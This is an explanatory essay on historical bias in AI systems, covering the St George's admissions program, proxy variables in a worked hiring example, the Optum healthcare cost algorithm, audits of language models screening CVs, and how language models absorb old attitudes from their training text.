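# Historical Bias in AI Systems and Uncritical Trust in Their Judgements

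## What historical bias is and why trust in AI makes it worse

Historical bias is bias that an AI system inherits from a prejudiced or unequal past. Developers build most AI systems from records of past decisions, measurements and texts, and a system that reproduces those records well will also reproduce any prejudice in them. Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use such systems to rank people, and chatbots are built in much the same way. The amount of harm depends partly on the people who read the output. Someone can argue with a colleague they suspect of prejudice, but may accept a computer's score without asking where it came from. Carl Öhman warns of a "tyranny of the past" even from systems free of bias.

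### The admissions program at St George's

One of the earliest well-documented cases predates modern machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of student applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected about three-quarters of applicants at this stage, based on the written form alone, while about 70% of those who reached an interview received an offer. Franglen mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped that a program would treat every form alike, because human assessors were inconsistent.

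He studied how he and his colleagues graded applicants, wrote rules to match, and kept revising them. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. Later accounts tend to describe this as agreement on 90 to 95% of applicants, but a correlation measures how closely two sets of grades rise and fall together. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form had no question about race, so the program used surname and place of birth as proxies, or stand-in variables, to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian".

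In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, happened to pass an office where a junior administrator, William Evans, was putting applications through the program. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls asking Evans to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man. The score was 19, low enough for an interview. Evans then entered the same applicant as a non-white woman, and the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point gap fits the penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports from the official inquiry, which were up to 15 points for a non-European name and three points on average for being a woman.

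Collier and the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, then the public body responsible for tackling race discrimination in Britain. City St George's' *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych* recounts that the two had published evidence of discrimination in London medical schools that same year. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records that the Commission's report came out on 25 February 1988 and that the school accepted that the allegations were proven. *A Blot on the Profession* reports that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Over the four years of full use, that would be up to 240 people. The school later offered places to three of them.

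### How training works

Developers now get a computer to do automatically what Franglen did by hand. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), a widely used classification of the ways machine learning goes wrong, illustrates the process with a bank that wants to automate loan approvals. Say the bank has records on 1,000 people. Each record holds details, such as income and occupation, and a result, such as whether the person repaid an earlier loan. The developers want the model to predict this result, which is called the target.

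The model is a formula with many adjustable settings. At first, its predictions are useless. A training procedure repeatedly compares the predictions with the recorded results and changes the settings slightly to reduce the mismatch. In the loan example, the team trains the model on 600 records, uses another 100 to choose between versions, and tests the chosen version on the remaining 300, which were not used in either step. If the test goes well, the bank applies the formula to new applicants, whose results nobody knows yet.

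Training looks for the function *f* that minimizes the average of *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over the examples. Here *x* is a person's details, *y* is the recorded result, and *J* is a penalty that grows with the mismatch between prediction and record. Nothing in that expression measures whether *y* was a fair decision. If *y* means "the selectors invited this person to interview", then the best possible *f* picks the people the selectors would have invited, whatever their reasons. Xiaochang Li makes the general point in Issues in Science and Technology's *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* that data-driven methods predict the likely output of a process without describing or explaining the process.

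The final test usually misses the same bias, because the records held back for it come from the same historical data. In 1979, for example, St George's put every application through both the program and the human assessors, and judged the program against the assessors' grades. A version without the penalties for women and for non-European names would presumably have matched those grades less well, and so looked worse.

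### Accurate data can still be biased

People often explain cases like this by saying that "the data was biased", but that phrase covers several faults that need different remedies. Historical bias, as Suresh and Guttag define it, "arises even if data is perfectly measured and sampled", because the world as it is or was leads to a model with harmful outputs. The first version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), illustrates this with image search. In 2018, women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, the largest firms in the United States. A search engine that returned pictures of chief executives in that proportion would be accurate, but it would also give users the impression that chief executives are men.

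Unrepresentative sampling, which they call representation bias, is a different problem. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, took about 45% of its images from the United States and only 1% from China. Models built on it did worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in a photograph from Pakistan or India, because the collection had too few such bridegrooms even though there were plenty in the world.

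Faulty measurement is a separate problem. If a company judges its factory workers by their recorded errors but inspects one site far more often than the others, that site will have more recorded errors even if its workers are just as careful.

The difference matters in practice when someone tries to fix a model by collecting more data. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women because few of the records come from women. She adds more women's records and the model improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts who will suit a laboratory job, trained on people's ratings of earlier candidates, and it also performs poorly for women. He adds many more women's records, but his model doesn't improve because the new ratings come from similarly biased raters.

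Suresh and Guttag class this hiring example as measurement bias, because the ratings are a poor measure of how qualified someone is. Whether St George's was a case of historical bias or measurement bias seems to depend on what we take the old gradings to represent. They were an accurate record of how the panel treated applicants, in which case the prejudice lay in the world they described, but they were a faulty measure of who would make a good doctor. Suresh and Guttag allow for both readings, and say that their categories overlap. The first is more useful here because it explains why nothing looked wrong, since the program did what Franglen had designed it to do.

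Calling accurate data biased requires a value judgement, and the 2019 version describes historical bias as a "normative concern with the state of the world". An economist who wants to know how many women ran large companies in 2018 needs the 5% figure. The same figure becomes a problem when a system uses it to decide what a chief executive looks like or who should be on a shortlist. Inspecting the data alone cannot show which way it is being used.

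### Inherited outcomes and inherited norms

A model can learn from the past a distribution of outcomes, meaning who got the jobs, loans or places, or it can learn a norm about who was fit for them. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an influential legal analysis, Barocas and Selbst (2014) draw a similar distinction between data that pass on the prejudices of earlier decision makers and data that reflect biases in society at large.

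Decisions can produce unequal outcomes even when the person making them isn't prejudiced. Imagine an engineering firm in a town where only the boys' schools taught physics. Its managers could have held every applicant to the same standard and still hired almost only men, and a model trained on their files would learn to predict that successful applicants are men. Testimony to the EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, attributed much of present-day inequality to "institutional" discrimination of this general kind rather than to decision-makers' irrational prejudice.

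St George's shows the reverse, a prejudiced norm behind respectable outcomes. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, so on those numbers it looked like one of the better schools in London. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains that many applicants whom the program had marked down went on to get the grades and entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill empty places once exam results are out. Clearing accounted for 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants and 11% of its Caucasian entrants. Checking only the make-up of the student body would not have revealed the prejudiced norm, but Collier found it in a few minutes by holding the application fixed and changing the applicant's sex and race.

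"Few women have held this post" may be true, and it does harm only when someone treats it as a reason to pass over the next woman. But "Women are less suited to this post" is already a judgement about women, and a model that has learned it will apply it to people whose suitability the old statistics can't predict.

Norms are also hard to see while people still hold them. *A Blot on the Profession* condemned the school without reservation and argued for crèches so that women doctors could combine work and family. Yet the editorial also found it "easy to see why women might be discriminated against", given the risk that they would want time off, and called this an unpopular but valid point. Few medical journals would print that sentence now, but it is still in the archive with a great many others like it, and chatbots learn from such text.

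A recent case suggests how such an attitude can reappear as neutral advice. In August 2026 people typed "I am alone with" and a nationality into Google, whose search page puts an AI-written summary above the results. *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* (Capoccia, 2026) reports that the answer varied considerably with the nationality. When one user named an Indian or a Chinese companion, the summary advised her to move to a crowded public place and call an emergency contact if she felt in danger. Users chose which answers to post, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Still, the summary gave safety advice rather than an opinion about Indians that a reader could dispute.

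### Why a score is harder to challenge than an opinion

An epistemic authority is a person or system whose word you give special weight on a subject because they are in a much better position than you to know about it. Most people reasonably treat radiologists this way, but philosophers disagree about when an AI system has earned the same treatment. Human oversight means that a person can examine, question and overrule a system's output. Treating the system as an epistemic authority can weaken this oversight, because the more authoritative someone considers its output, the less reason they have to overrule it.

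St George's had oversight, at least on paper. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and, Collier writes, saw nothing wrong. Some years later, staff worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants looked at the rules and noticed that name and place of birth affected the score. According to IEEE Spectrum, Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on previous admissions and would make only a marginal difference. A selector who said he marked down foreign names because the school had always done so would have been admitting to discrimination, but when a program did the same, its basis in past decisions sounded like evidence that the rule was sound.

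The program also made it unclear whom to argue with. When Collier wrote four letters to the Dean asking how the school chose its students, he got one reply, which did not address his concerns, and a remark in the corridor that he would not understand the computer program. Nobody could have dismissed his questions that way if a colleague had been judging the application forms. Many staff did not know what the program contained, and the Commission found that many regarded it as unquestionable. The Commission recommended that everyone involved in selection should have a duty to find out what such a program does, and that no one person should have sole charge of any stage.

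Automation also increases the scale of the bias. A prejudiced assessor works alongside others who may grade differently, so some applicants avoid the prejudice. After 1982 the same program assessed every applicant. Franglen had hoped this consistency would make selection fairer, but it meant that no other assessor could disagree with the program.

Misplaced trust does not explain everything that happened, though. Evans raised the problem internally in 1984, and by Collier's account his line manager told him to keep it confidential, in part so that Collier would not hear of it. Such concealment would have worked just as well with a paper system. The school said it had not known that race was in the program.

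However, the program also made the discrimination far easier to prove. A later study, reported by The Independent, found that applicants with non-European surnames were significantly less likely to get in at 12 of 28 British medical schools. St George's stood out because its prejudice was written down as rules, with points attached, that investigators could read. A human assessor's decisions can't be re-run under the same conditions with only a name changed. Modern models rarely contain anything as easy to read as a 15-point penalty, but anyone with access to them can still repeat Collier's experiment by changing one detail and comparing the answers.

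However, someone has to think of running such an experiment, and people are less likely to do so when a system seems neutral. Élise Degrave, a professor of digital law at the University of Namur, told The Brussels Times for *Is AI racist?* (2026) that an algorithm can give discrimination "the appearance of scientific objectivity". At St George's, the program had been choosing the school's interviewees for four years before anyone tried the experiment, which took a few minutes.

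## How a model turns past decisions into a rule for new ones

Training fits a model to past records, so a model trained on an employer's old hiring files estimates how likely the earlier managers would have been to hire a new applicant. That estimate is a good guide to merit only if those managers judged merit well.

### What the score estimates

In symbols, the score is

*s*(*x*) = P(*D* = 1 | *X* = *x*)

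*X* stands for the details on the application form, and *x* for one applicant's details, say a chemistry degree and six years' experience. *D* is the old decision, 1 for hired and 0 for rejected. P means probability and the vertical bar means "given", so *s*(*x*) is the probability that the managers hired an applicant with details *x*. The employer would rather have P(*Q* = 1 | *X* = *x*), where *Q* = 1 means that the applicant is qualified. The form may contain good evidence about *Q*, such as a skills test result, but the training procedure compares the score only with *D*.

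Suppose 200 past applicants have identical details and the managers hired 152 of them. The model can't tell the 200 apart, so it has to give them all the same score, and training favours the score with the lowest total penalty for mismatches with the record. If the penalty is the squared difference between the score and the record, the best score is 152/200, or 0.76, the share hired. The penalty that developers more often use for yes-or-no targets gives the same answer. Real applications vary too much to count shares this way, so a real model also draws on similar applicants, but it is still estimating the probability that the managers would hire someone with those details.

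### A worked example

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B applied to a firm. In each group, 200 were qualified, as shown by a skills test on the application form. The managers hired 80% of the qualified applicants from A, 40% of those from B, and nobody who was unqualified. They therefore hired 160 people from A and 80 from B, a 2:1 disparity between equally qualified groups.

The developers know about this history and delete the group column before training. The form still lists each applicant's school, though. School 1 taught 90% of group A and 10% of group B, School 2 taught everyone else, and neither school produced a larger share of qualified applicants than the other. The qualified applicants then look like this:

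| Qualified applicants | Number | Managers hired | Model's score | Model shortlists at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, School 1 | 180 | 144 | 0.76 | 180 |
| Group B, School 1 | 20 | 8 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Group A, School 2 | 20 | 16 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Group B, School 2 | 180 | 72 | 0.44 | 0 |

The managers in this story paid no attention to schools. They looked at the applicant's group, and School 1 predicts their decisions only because most of its qualified applicants came from A. The general formula, with *g* standing for the group, is

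*s*(*x*) = Σ P(*g* | *x*) × P(*D* = 1 | *x*, *g*)

where Σ means that we add up the terms for A and B. The score is an average of how the managers treated each group, weighted by how common that group is among applicants with the same details. For a qualified applicant from School 1 this gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, and for one from School 2 it gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44. Deleting the group column removes *g* from the form, but P(*g* | *x*) is still there for the model to pick up through the school, which has become a proxy.

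Deleting the column does have some effect. If the developers had kept it, every qualified applicant from A would score 0.8 and every one from B 0.4, so a cut-off of 0.5 would shortlist all the qualified applicants from A and none from B. Without the column, 20 qualified people from B are shortlisted. But 20 qualified people from A now miss out because they went to the school that most of B attended, even though the managers had never held that school against anyone.

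### How a cut-off makes the disparity larger

The model's scores are less unequal than the managers' decisions were. Qualified applicants from A score 0.728 on average and those from B score 0.472, a ratio of about 1.5:1, because school is an imperfect guide to group. But the disparity grows when the firm uses the scores to make decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, it shortlists 180 of the 200 qualified applicants from A and 20 of the 200 from B, a ratio of 9:1, compared with 2:1 under the managers. Qualified applicants from B who went to School 2 no longer have any chance of being shortlisted, whereas they had a 40% chance under the managers.

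With a cut-off of 0.4, the firm would shortlist all 400 qualified applicants and the disparity would disappear. But a firm that can interview only 200 people can't do that, and if it picks the applicants with the highest scores, they will all come from School 1.

The usual test of accuracy doesn't reveal any of this, and a developer who relied on it would choose the unfair model over a perfectly fair rule. The model matches the record on all 600 unqualified applicants, on the 152 people from School 1 whom the managers hired, and on the 112 qualified people from School 2 whom they rejected, which makes 864 cases out of 1,000, or 86.4%. A fair rule that shortlisted every qualified applicant would match the record in only 84% of cases, because the test would count it as wrong on the 160 qualified people whom the managers rejected.

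Real forms contain dozens of proxies, most of them weaker than the school in this example, and many are also relevant to the decision. The computer scientists Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss this problem for parole in a 2020 *Nature* essay, which appears in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A developer can delete ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but biased policing may have affected that number too. Kusner and Loftus argue that if most of the data is biased in this way, the developer must either discard nearly all of it or keep data known to be biased.

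Amazon seems to have run into this problem with an experimental recruiting tool that Reuters reported on in 2018. According to The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV* (2026), the company trained the tool on ten years of applications to a mostly male engineering workforce. The tool marked down graduates of at least two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon neutralised those signals but dropped the project because it couldn't be sure the tool wouldn't use other proxies. The case is famous mainly because the company found the fault in its own system. It is weak evidence of how common such faults are and of what today's tools do.

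### When the target is the wrong quantity

In the hiring example, the record contains a prejudiced judgement. A model can produce a similar result from a record with no judgements of people if its developers train it to predict a poor stand-in for what they care about. The best-documented case is a program that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care.

Care management schemes give patients with complicated illnesses more attention from nurses and more appointments with their own doctors. Places are expensive, so health systems buy software that ranks patients by predicted need. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, predictions and target of one such ranking program, along with the patients' later outcomes. Outside researchers rarely see this information. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539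 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile for its scheme and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The program did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical cost for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. Its makers reasoned that sicker people need more care and therefore cost more to treat, which is true on average.

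The researchers then checked whether Black and White patients with the same score were alike in other ways. Their test for the absence of bias is

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

where *R* is the risk score, *Y* is an outcome and E means the average. With cost as *Y*, the program roughly passed. In the top 5% of scores, for instance, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. With health as *Y* it failed badly. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average against 3.8 for White patients, and at the same scores they also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more kidney failure.

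Both results hold because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but a sick person might still get less care because of transport, work, childcare, distrust of doctors, or how doctors treat them. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". To estimate how much this mattered, they simulated a fairer selection by repeatedly replacing a healthier White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

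They also trained three new models by the same method on the same kind of data, excluding race, and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. But the illness model was less effective at identifying high-spending patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those the total-cost model ranked highest. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the program exists to save money or to look after the sickest people, and its purpose included some of each.

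Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest people within each band of scores.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the patients came from a single hospital. But the program's maker, identified as Optum in KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019), repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the maker then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The 2019 paper describes this as a first step towards a future version of the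 product.

Regulators and researchers have since taken up the problem. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists a news report that New York's insurance regulator would investigate the program. In 2020, Congress asked a federal health agency to review the use of race and ethnicity in medical algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) proposes two fairer formulas for paying the private insurers in Medicare Advantage, which spends more than $450 billion a year.

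*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that compares possible targets to spot a bad one before anyone uses it, and tests it on the cost example with records from only 1,024 patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that an ordinary validity test would have approved cost, because cost is a reliable, well-measured indicator of how much care people use. But it doesn't indicate how much care people need when some have worse access to it.

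### Audits of language models that screen applicants

An employer no longer needs its own files to automate screening. It can give a job advert and a CV to a language model, which is trained to predict the next piece of text, and ask for a verdict. Such a model hasn't learned to predict a single *D*. Any attitudes it has come from the huge body of text it was trained on and from post-training, the later training that shapes how it answers. An employer can find out how the model treats applicants only by testing it, much as Collier did at St George's.

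*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the largest recent test of this kind. The researchers took about 6,000 real American adverts for entry-level jobs and made up four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers showed each applicant separately to 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, and asked each model to say "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview.

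The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, showed the pattern expected from historical bias. It answered yes only for the White name in 953 pairs and only for the Black name in 443, a net gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. This is very close to the gap among human employers in a field experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent out some 83,000 fictitious applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the gap in that experiment as 2.1 points, while Gao and colleagues use 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer.

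None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Four showed no clear gap and nine favoured Black names, though two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The largest gap was 3.01 points, in a small model from Meta. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with results favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or sex.

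These results are evidence against the idea that a model must repeat the prejudices in its data. Gao and colleagues think post-training first pushed the models past equality and later brought some of them back towards it. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates and suspected the same cause, but neither team tested it. A preference for Black names is still unequal treatment. Meta's small model gave the two applicants different answers in 15% of pairs. Most of those differences cancelled out in the average, but an individual applicant could still lose an interview because of their name.

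A widely quoted 2024 study from the University of Washington seems to contradict this. HR Dive reports that across 550 real CVs, the AI tools in the study preferred the White-associated name in 85% of cases but the female-associated name in just 11%. The tools were three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and rank CVs by how closely they match an advert. They don't give a verdict as a chatbot does, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would decide.

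The way an employer asks the question also matters. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) summarises an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5, which favoured men when it had to answer yes or no, gave women higher scores here. Compared with White men, it gave Black women 0.38 points more and Black men 0.30 points less, so an audit that grouped all Black applicants together would have missed most of the effect. With a cut-off of 80, these small differences would raise Black women's chance of going forward by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4.

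Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and had five models, most of them fairly old, estimate what the applicant should earn. Every model's average estimate was between 1% and 3% higher for the male version. Part of the gap arose because the researchers had deliberately worded the versions differently, describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that were acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that were acting as a senior expert.

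### What a change of name can miss

An audit that changes only the name can't detect a bias that works through other details. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to separate the ways sex or race might affect a score. They generated 60,884 CVs for five occupations from American population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states varied between groups roughly as they do in real life. They then split the total effect of, say, being a man into a part that runs through qualifications, a part that runs through name and address as proxies, and a remainder they call the direct effect.

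In 80 of the researchers' tests, the CV stated neither sex nor race and carried no photograph, yet they still found a direct effect in 49 of them. They conclude that the models inferred the missing attribute from other details and used it. A model that sees only a CV can't learn an applicant's sex from anywhere else, so this "direct" effect must run through details that the researchers' categories for names, places and qualifications don't fully capture. The group it favoured also varied between tests. Even so, this is good evidence that leaving an attribute off the form doesn't stop it from affecting the score. In six of the 120 tests, opposite effects cancelled out, so an auditor who compared only the average scores of men and women would have found nothing.

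Other studies point to the same kinds of proxy. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models were less biased about sex and race but still significantly biased about educational background, which can act as a proxy just as the school did in the worked example. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues had two models score interview transcripts from 100 British-based and 100 Indian job seekers. The Indian transcripts scored lower even after the researchers removed names and places. Swapping the names in the Indian transcripts for ones that signalled a different sex, caste or region made no significant difference. The Indian group were all students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while the British-based group were older on average and native speakers of English, so some of the gap may reflect better answers from the British-based group.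 But the gap remained after the researchers allowed for sentence length, vocabulary and readability.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models prefer CVs they wrote themselves, a screening bias that has nothing to do with past decisions about people. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs.

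### When accurate prediction is a defence

Companies often respond to findings like these by saying that their model only predicts, and does so accurately. In a 2019 statement quoted in NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, for example, Optum welcomed the researchers' confirmation that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

That reply was true, and it would be a complete answer for some uses. An insurer setting next year's budget needs to know what its patients will cost, whatever the reasons, and a model that overestimated the cost of Black patients would make the budget wrong. But the reply does not justify a hospital using the same cost estimate to decide who gets a nurse, because the hospital needs to know who is ill.

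Accuracy is a real defence when the model predicts an outcome that the decision maker has good reason to care about and that isn't someone's opinion of the person. Loan repayment is a reasonable example, because a bank that turns people down for being likely to default is relying on something other than its old loan officers' views of them. But the bank only knows about repayment by people it lent to, so its records can't show how accurate the model is for the kinds of people it used to refuse. Kusner and Loftus also note that an employer who won't hire disabled people makes it harder for them to repay loans. The forecast may then be right about the applicant and still pass on the employer's discrimination. People disagree about how far a bank should make up for that, and better forecasts won't settle the disagreement.

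If the target is a judgement, such as "was hired" or "was rated highly by a supervisor", accuracy means agreement with the people whose fairness is in question. The program at St George's was accurate in this sense, and so is the model in the worked example, which is 2.4 percentage points more accurate than a fair rule because it copies the managers' prejudice.

An employer could reasonably argue that its experienced managers' decisions contain knowledge about merit that no form captures. In the worked example, everyone on the shortlist is qualified, and the model learned to value the skills test only because the managers did. But the model matches the record more closely whether it copies the managers' knowledge or their prejudice, so the employer can't use the accuracy figure to determine how much of each it has learned. The employer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same managers,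 such as work samples that someone marks without knowing who produced them.

American employment law makes a similar distinction. As Yu and colleagues explain, once applicants have shown that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, the employer can defend it by showing that its criteria are job-related and necessary for the business. A close match with past hiring doesn't by itself show either. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software is widely used by large American companies, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

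One way to check a target is to ask how its recorded values would change if the people who made the record had been fair and the people described in it had stayed the same. If the managers in the example had treated B as they treated A, another 80 qualified applicants from B would have been recorded as "hired" without being any better at the job. Most entries for loan repayment would stay the same. Medical cost falls in between because it depends on both the patient's illness and the care others were willing to provide. If Black patients had received as much care as equally ill White patients, their recorded costs would have been about $1,800 a year higher, and the same training procedure would have ranked them closer to where their health warranted.

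## How language models carry old attitudes in text

The hiring model in the worked example learned to predict only the managers' old decisions. A language model learns to predict each next word in its training text. Most of the people who wrote that text weren't deciding anything about anyone, but a model that predicts their words well also learns which traits they tended to mention alongside which groups.

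### What next-word prediction stores

During training, the model takes a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every word that might follow. (The real units are words and fragments of words.) The training procedure then checks which word the writer used and applies the penalty

−log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

where *w*ₜ is the writer's word and the others are the words before it. The penalty is zero if the model gave the writer's word a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Training lowers the average penalty over billions of words.

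Suppose "The nurse said that" comes before "she" 900 times in the text and before "he" 100 times. The model's average penalty is lowest when it gives "she" a probability of 0.9, for the same reason that the hiring model gave a score of 0.76 to people like those the managers had hired 76% of the time. If a program built on the model always picks the likeliest word, every nurse it writes about will be a woman. Like the hiring cut-off, this turns a pattern in the record, here 9:1, into a fixed rule in the output.

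A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and training gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. Most sentences that people type are new, and embeddings help the model handle them better than a table of counts would. What the model learns from sentences about nurses, such as an association with women, then also affects how it handles sentences about midwives. It can learn this association even if none of the writers held an opinion about women. If a newspaper mentions an immigrant group mainly in crime reports, training on those reports will make the embedding of the group's name more like those of words for crime, even if every report is accurate.

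Researchers can measure these associations. The usual measure of how close two embeddings **a** and **b** are is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

which is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. To see whether "engineer" leans male, a researcher compares it with the direction that runs from female words to male ones.

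In 2018 Garg and colleagues used embeddings to track stereotypes through a century of text, and found that the associations reflected the period the text came from. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes one of their tests on more recent text from Google News. Words such as "nurse" and "librarian" were associated more with women, and "carpenter" and "engineer" more with men. These associations correlated at 0.50 with the actual gender balance of the jobs, so real employment accounts for only about a quarter of the variation (0.50 squared).

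Embeddings from a century of text are better evidence of how people wrote about a group than of what they thought of it. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) cites later work in which embeddings did not always match what people believed, and matched less well for race than for gender.

### Which texts count most

Every copy of a passage adds to the total penalty, so a text that occurs thirty times in the training data has roughly thirty times the influence of a text that occurs once. For example, thirty websites might carry the same 1911 encyclopedia entry about a group of people, while ten scholars have since written separate articles contradicting it. Someone reading in a library would count one source against ten. But if all forty pages contain the same opening phrase, the model will give the 1911 continuation a probability of about 0.75.

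Developers remove duplicates, but the usual methods catch only near-identical text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes this process for a collection of about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. The program treated two documents as duplicates if they shared about 80% of their five-word sequences, and it removed 418 of some 298,000 documents. A scan in the old spelling shares few such sequences with a clean transcription in the new spelling, so two editions of the same book could both remain.

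Copyright law also makes old text easier to use. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) end their training data in 1930 because American works up to then are in the public domain, so anyone may scan, copy and republish them. Copying a book from 1975 usually requires a licence. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of historical text.

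The supply of old text depends on the institutions that digitise it and provide access to it. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) draws 97.7% of its 54 billion tokens from one collection of digitised books at Harvard Library. One institution digitised about four-fifths of Kocur's Polish text. Kocur says the best collection of the period's press is at Polona, the Polish National Library's site, but the data include none of it because the site blocked access to its text in the summer of 2026. Access has since opened, but only after Kocur had trained the models.

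None of this shows that old text dominates the training data of commercial chatbots. They learn mainly from the web, where most of the writing is recent. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) suggests that such models probably blend attitudes from many years, which seems the safest description. The training data does include old text, but nobody chose the proportion on merit, and outsiders cannot check it because the companies publish little about the mixture.

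### Who is missing from the record

Field and colleagues distinguish between whom a body of text describes and who wrote it. As an example of the first, they mention a well-known study of embeddings that had to change its list of test names because some African American names were too rare in the text to measure. As for who writes the text, surveys suggest that the editors of Wikipedia, a standard source of training text, come mainly from countries with White majorities.

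Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with consistent grammatical rules. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training sets are in this dialect, and developers' filters for low-quality text disproportionately remove documents written in it. A model can therefore learn much of what other people have written about the dialect's speakers while seeing very little that they wrote themselves.

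Text from older periods has gaps before anyone builds a dataset. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth relay Ahmad's argument that models of the past depend on which documents survived, which were digitised, and which languages dominated, and so risk repeating colonial hierarchies.

Even a complete archive would have gaps. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it hermeneutical injustice when people can't make an important experience understood because their society lacks the shared concepts for it. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) applies the idea to AI and repeats Fricker's example. In the 1960s, women faced sexual harassment at work but had no name for it, so others dismissed or misunderstood what they said. Personnel files from the time presumably contain few accounts of harassment, and describe those few as something else, such as a personality clash.

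Lockwood stretches the idea to cover diagnostic tools that misdiagnosed women with liver disease twice as often as men, because most of the patients in the data were men. That looks more like the sampling problem described earlier. More women's records might solve it, but more personnel files from 1965 wouldn't supply the missing concept of harassment. Today's models have that concept because later writers named harassment and wrote about it at length, but they can't have a concept for anything that still lacks a name.

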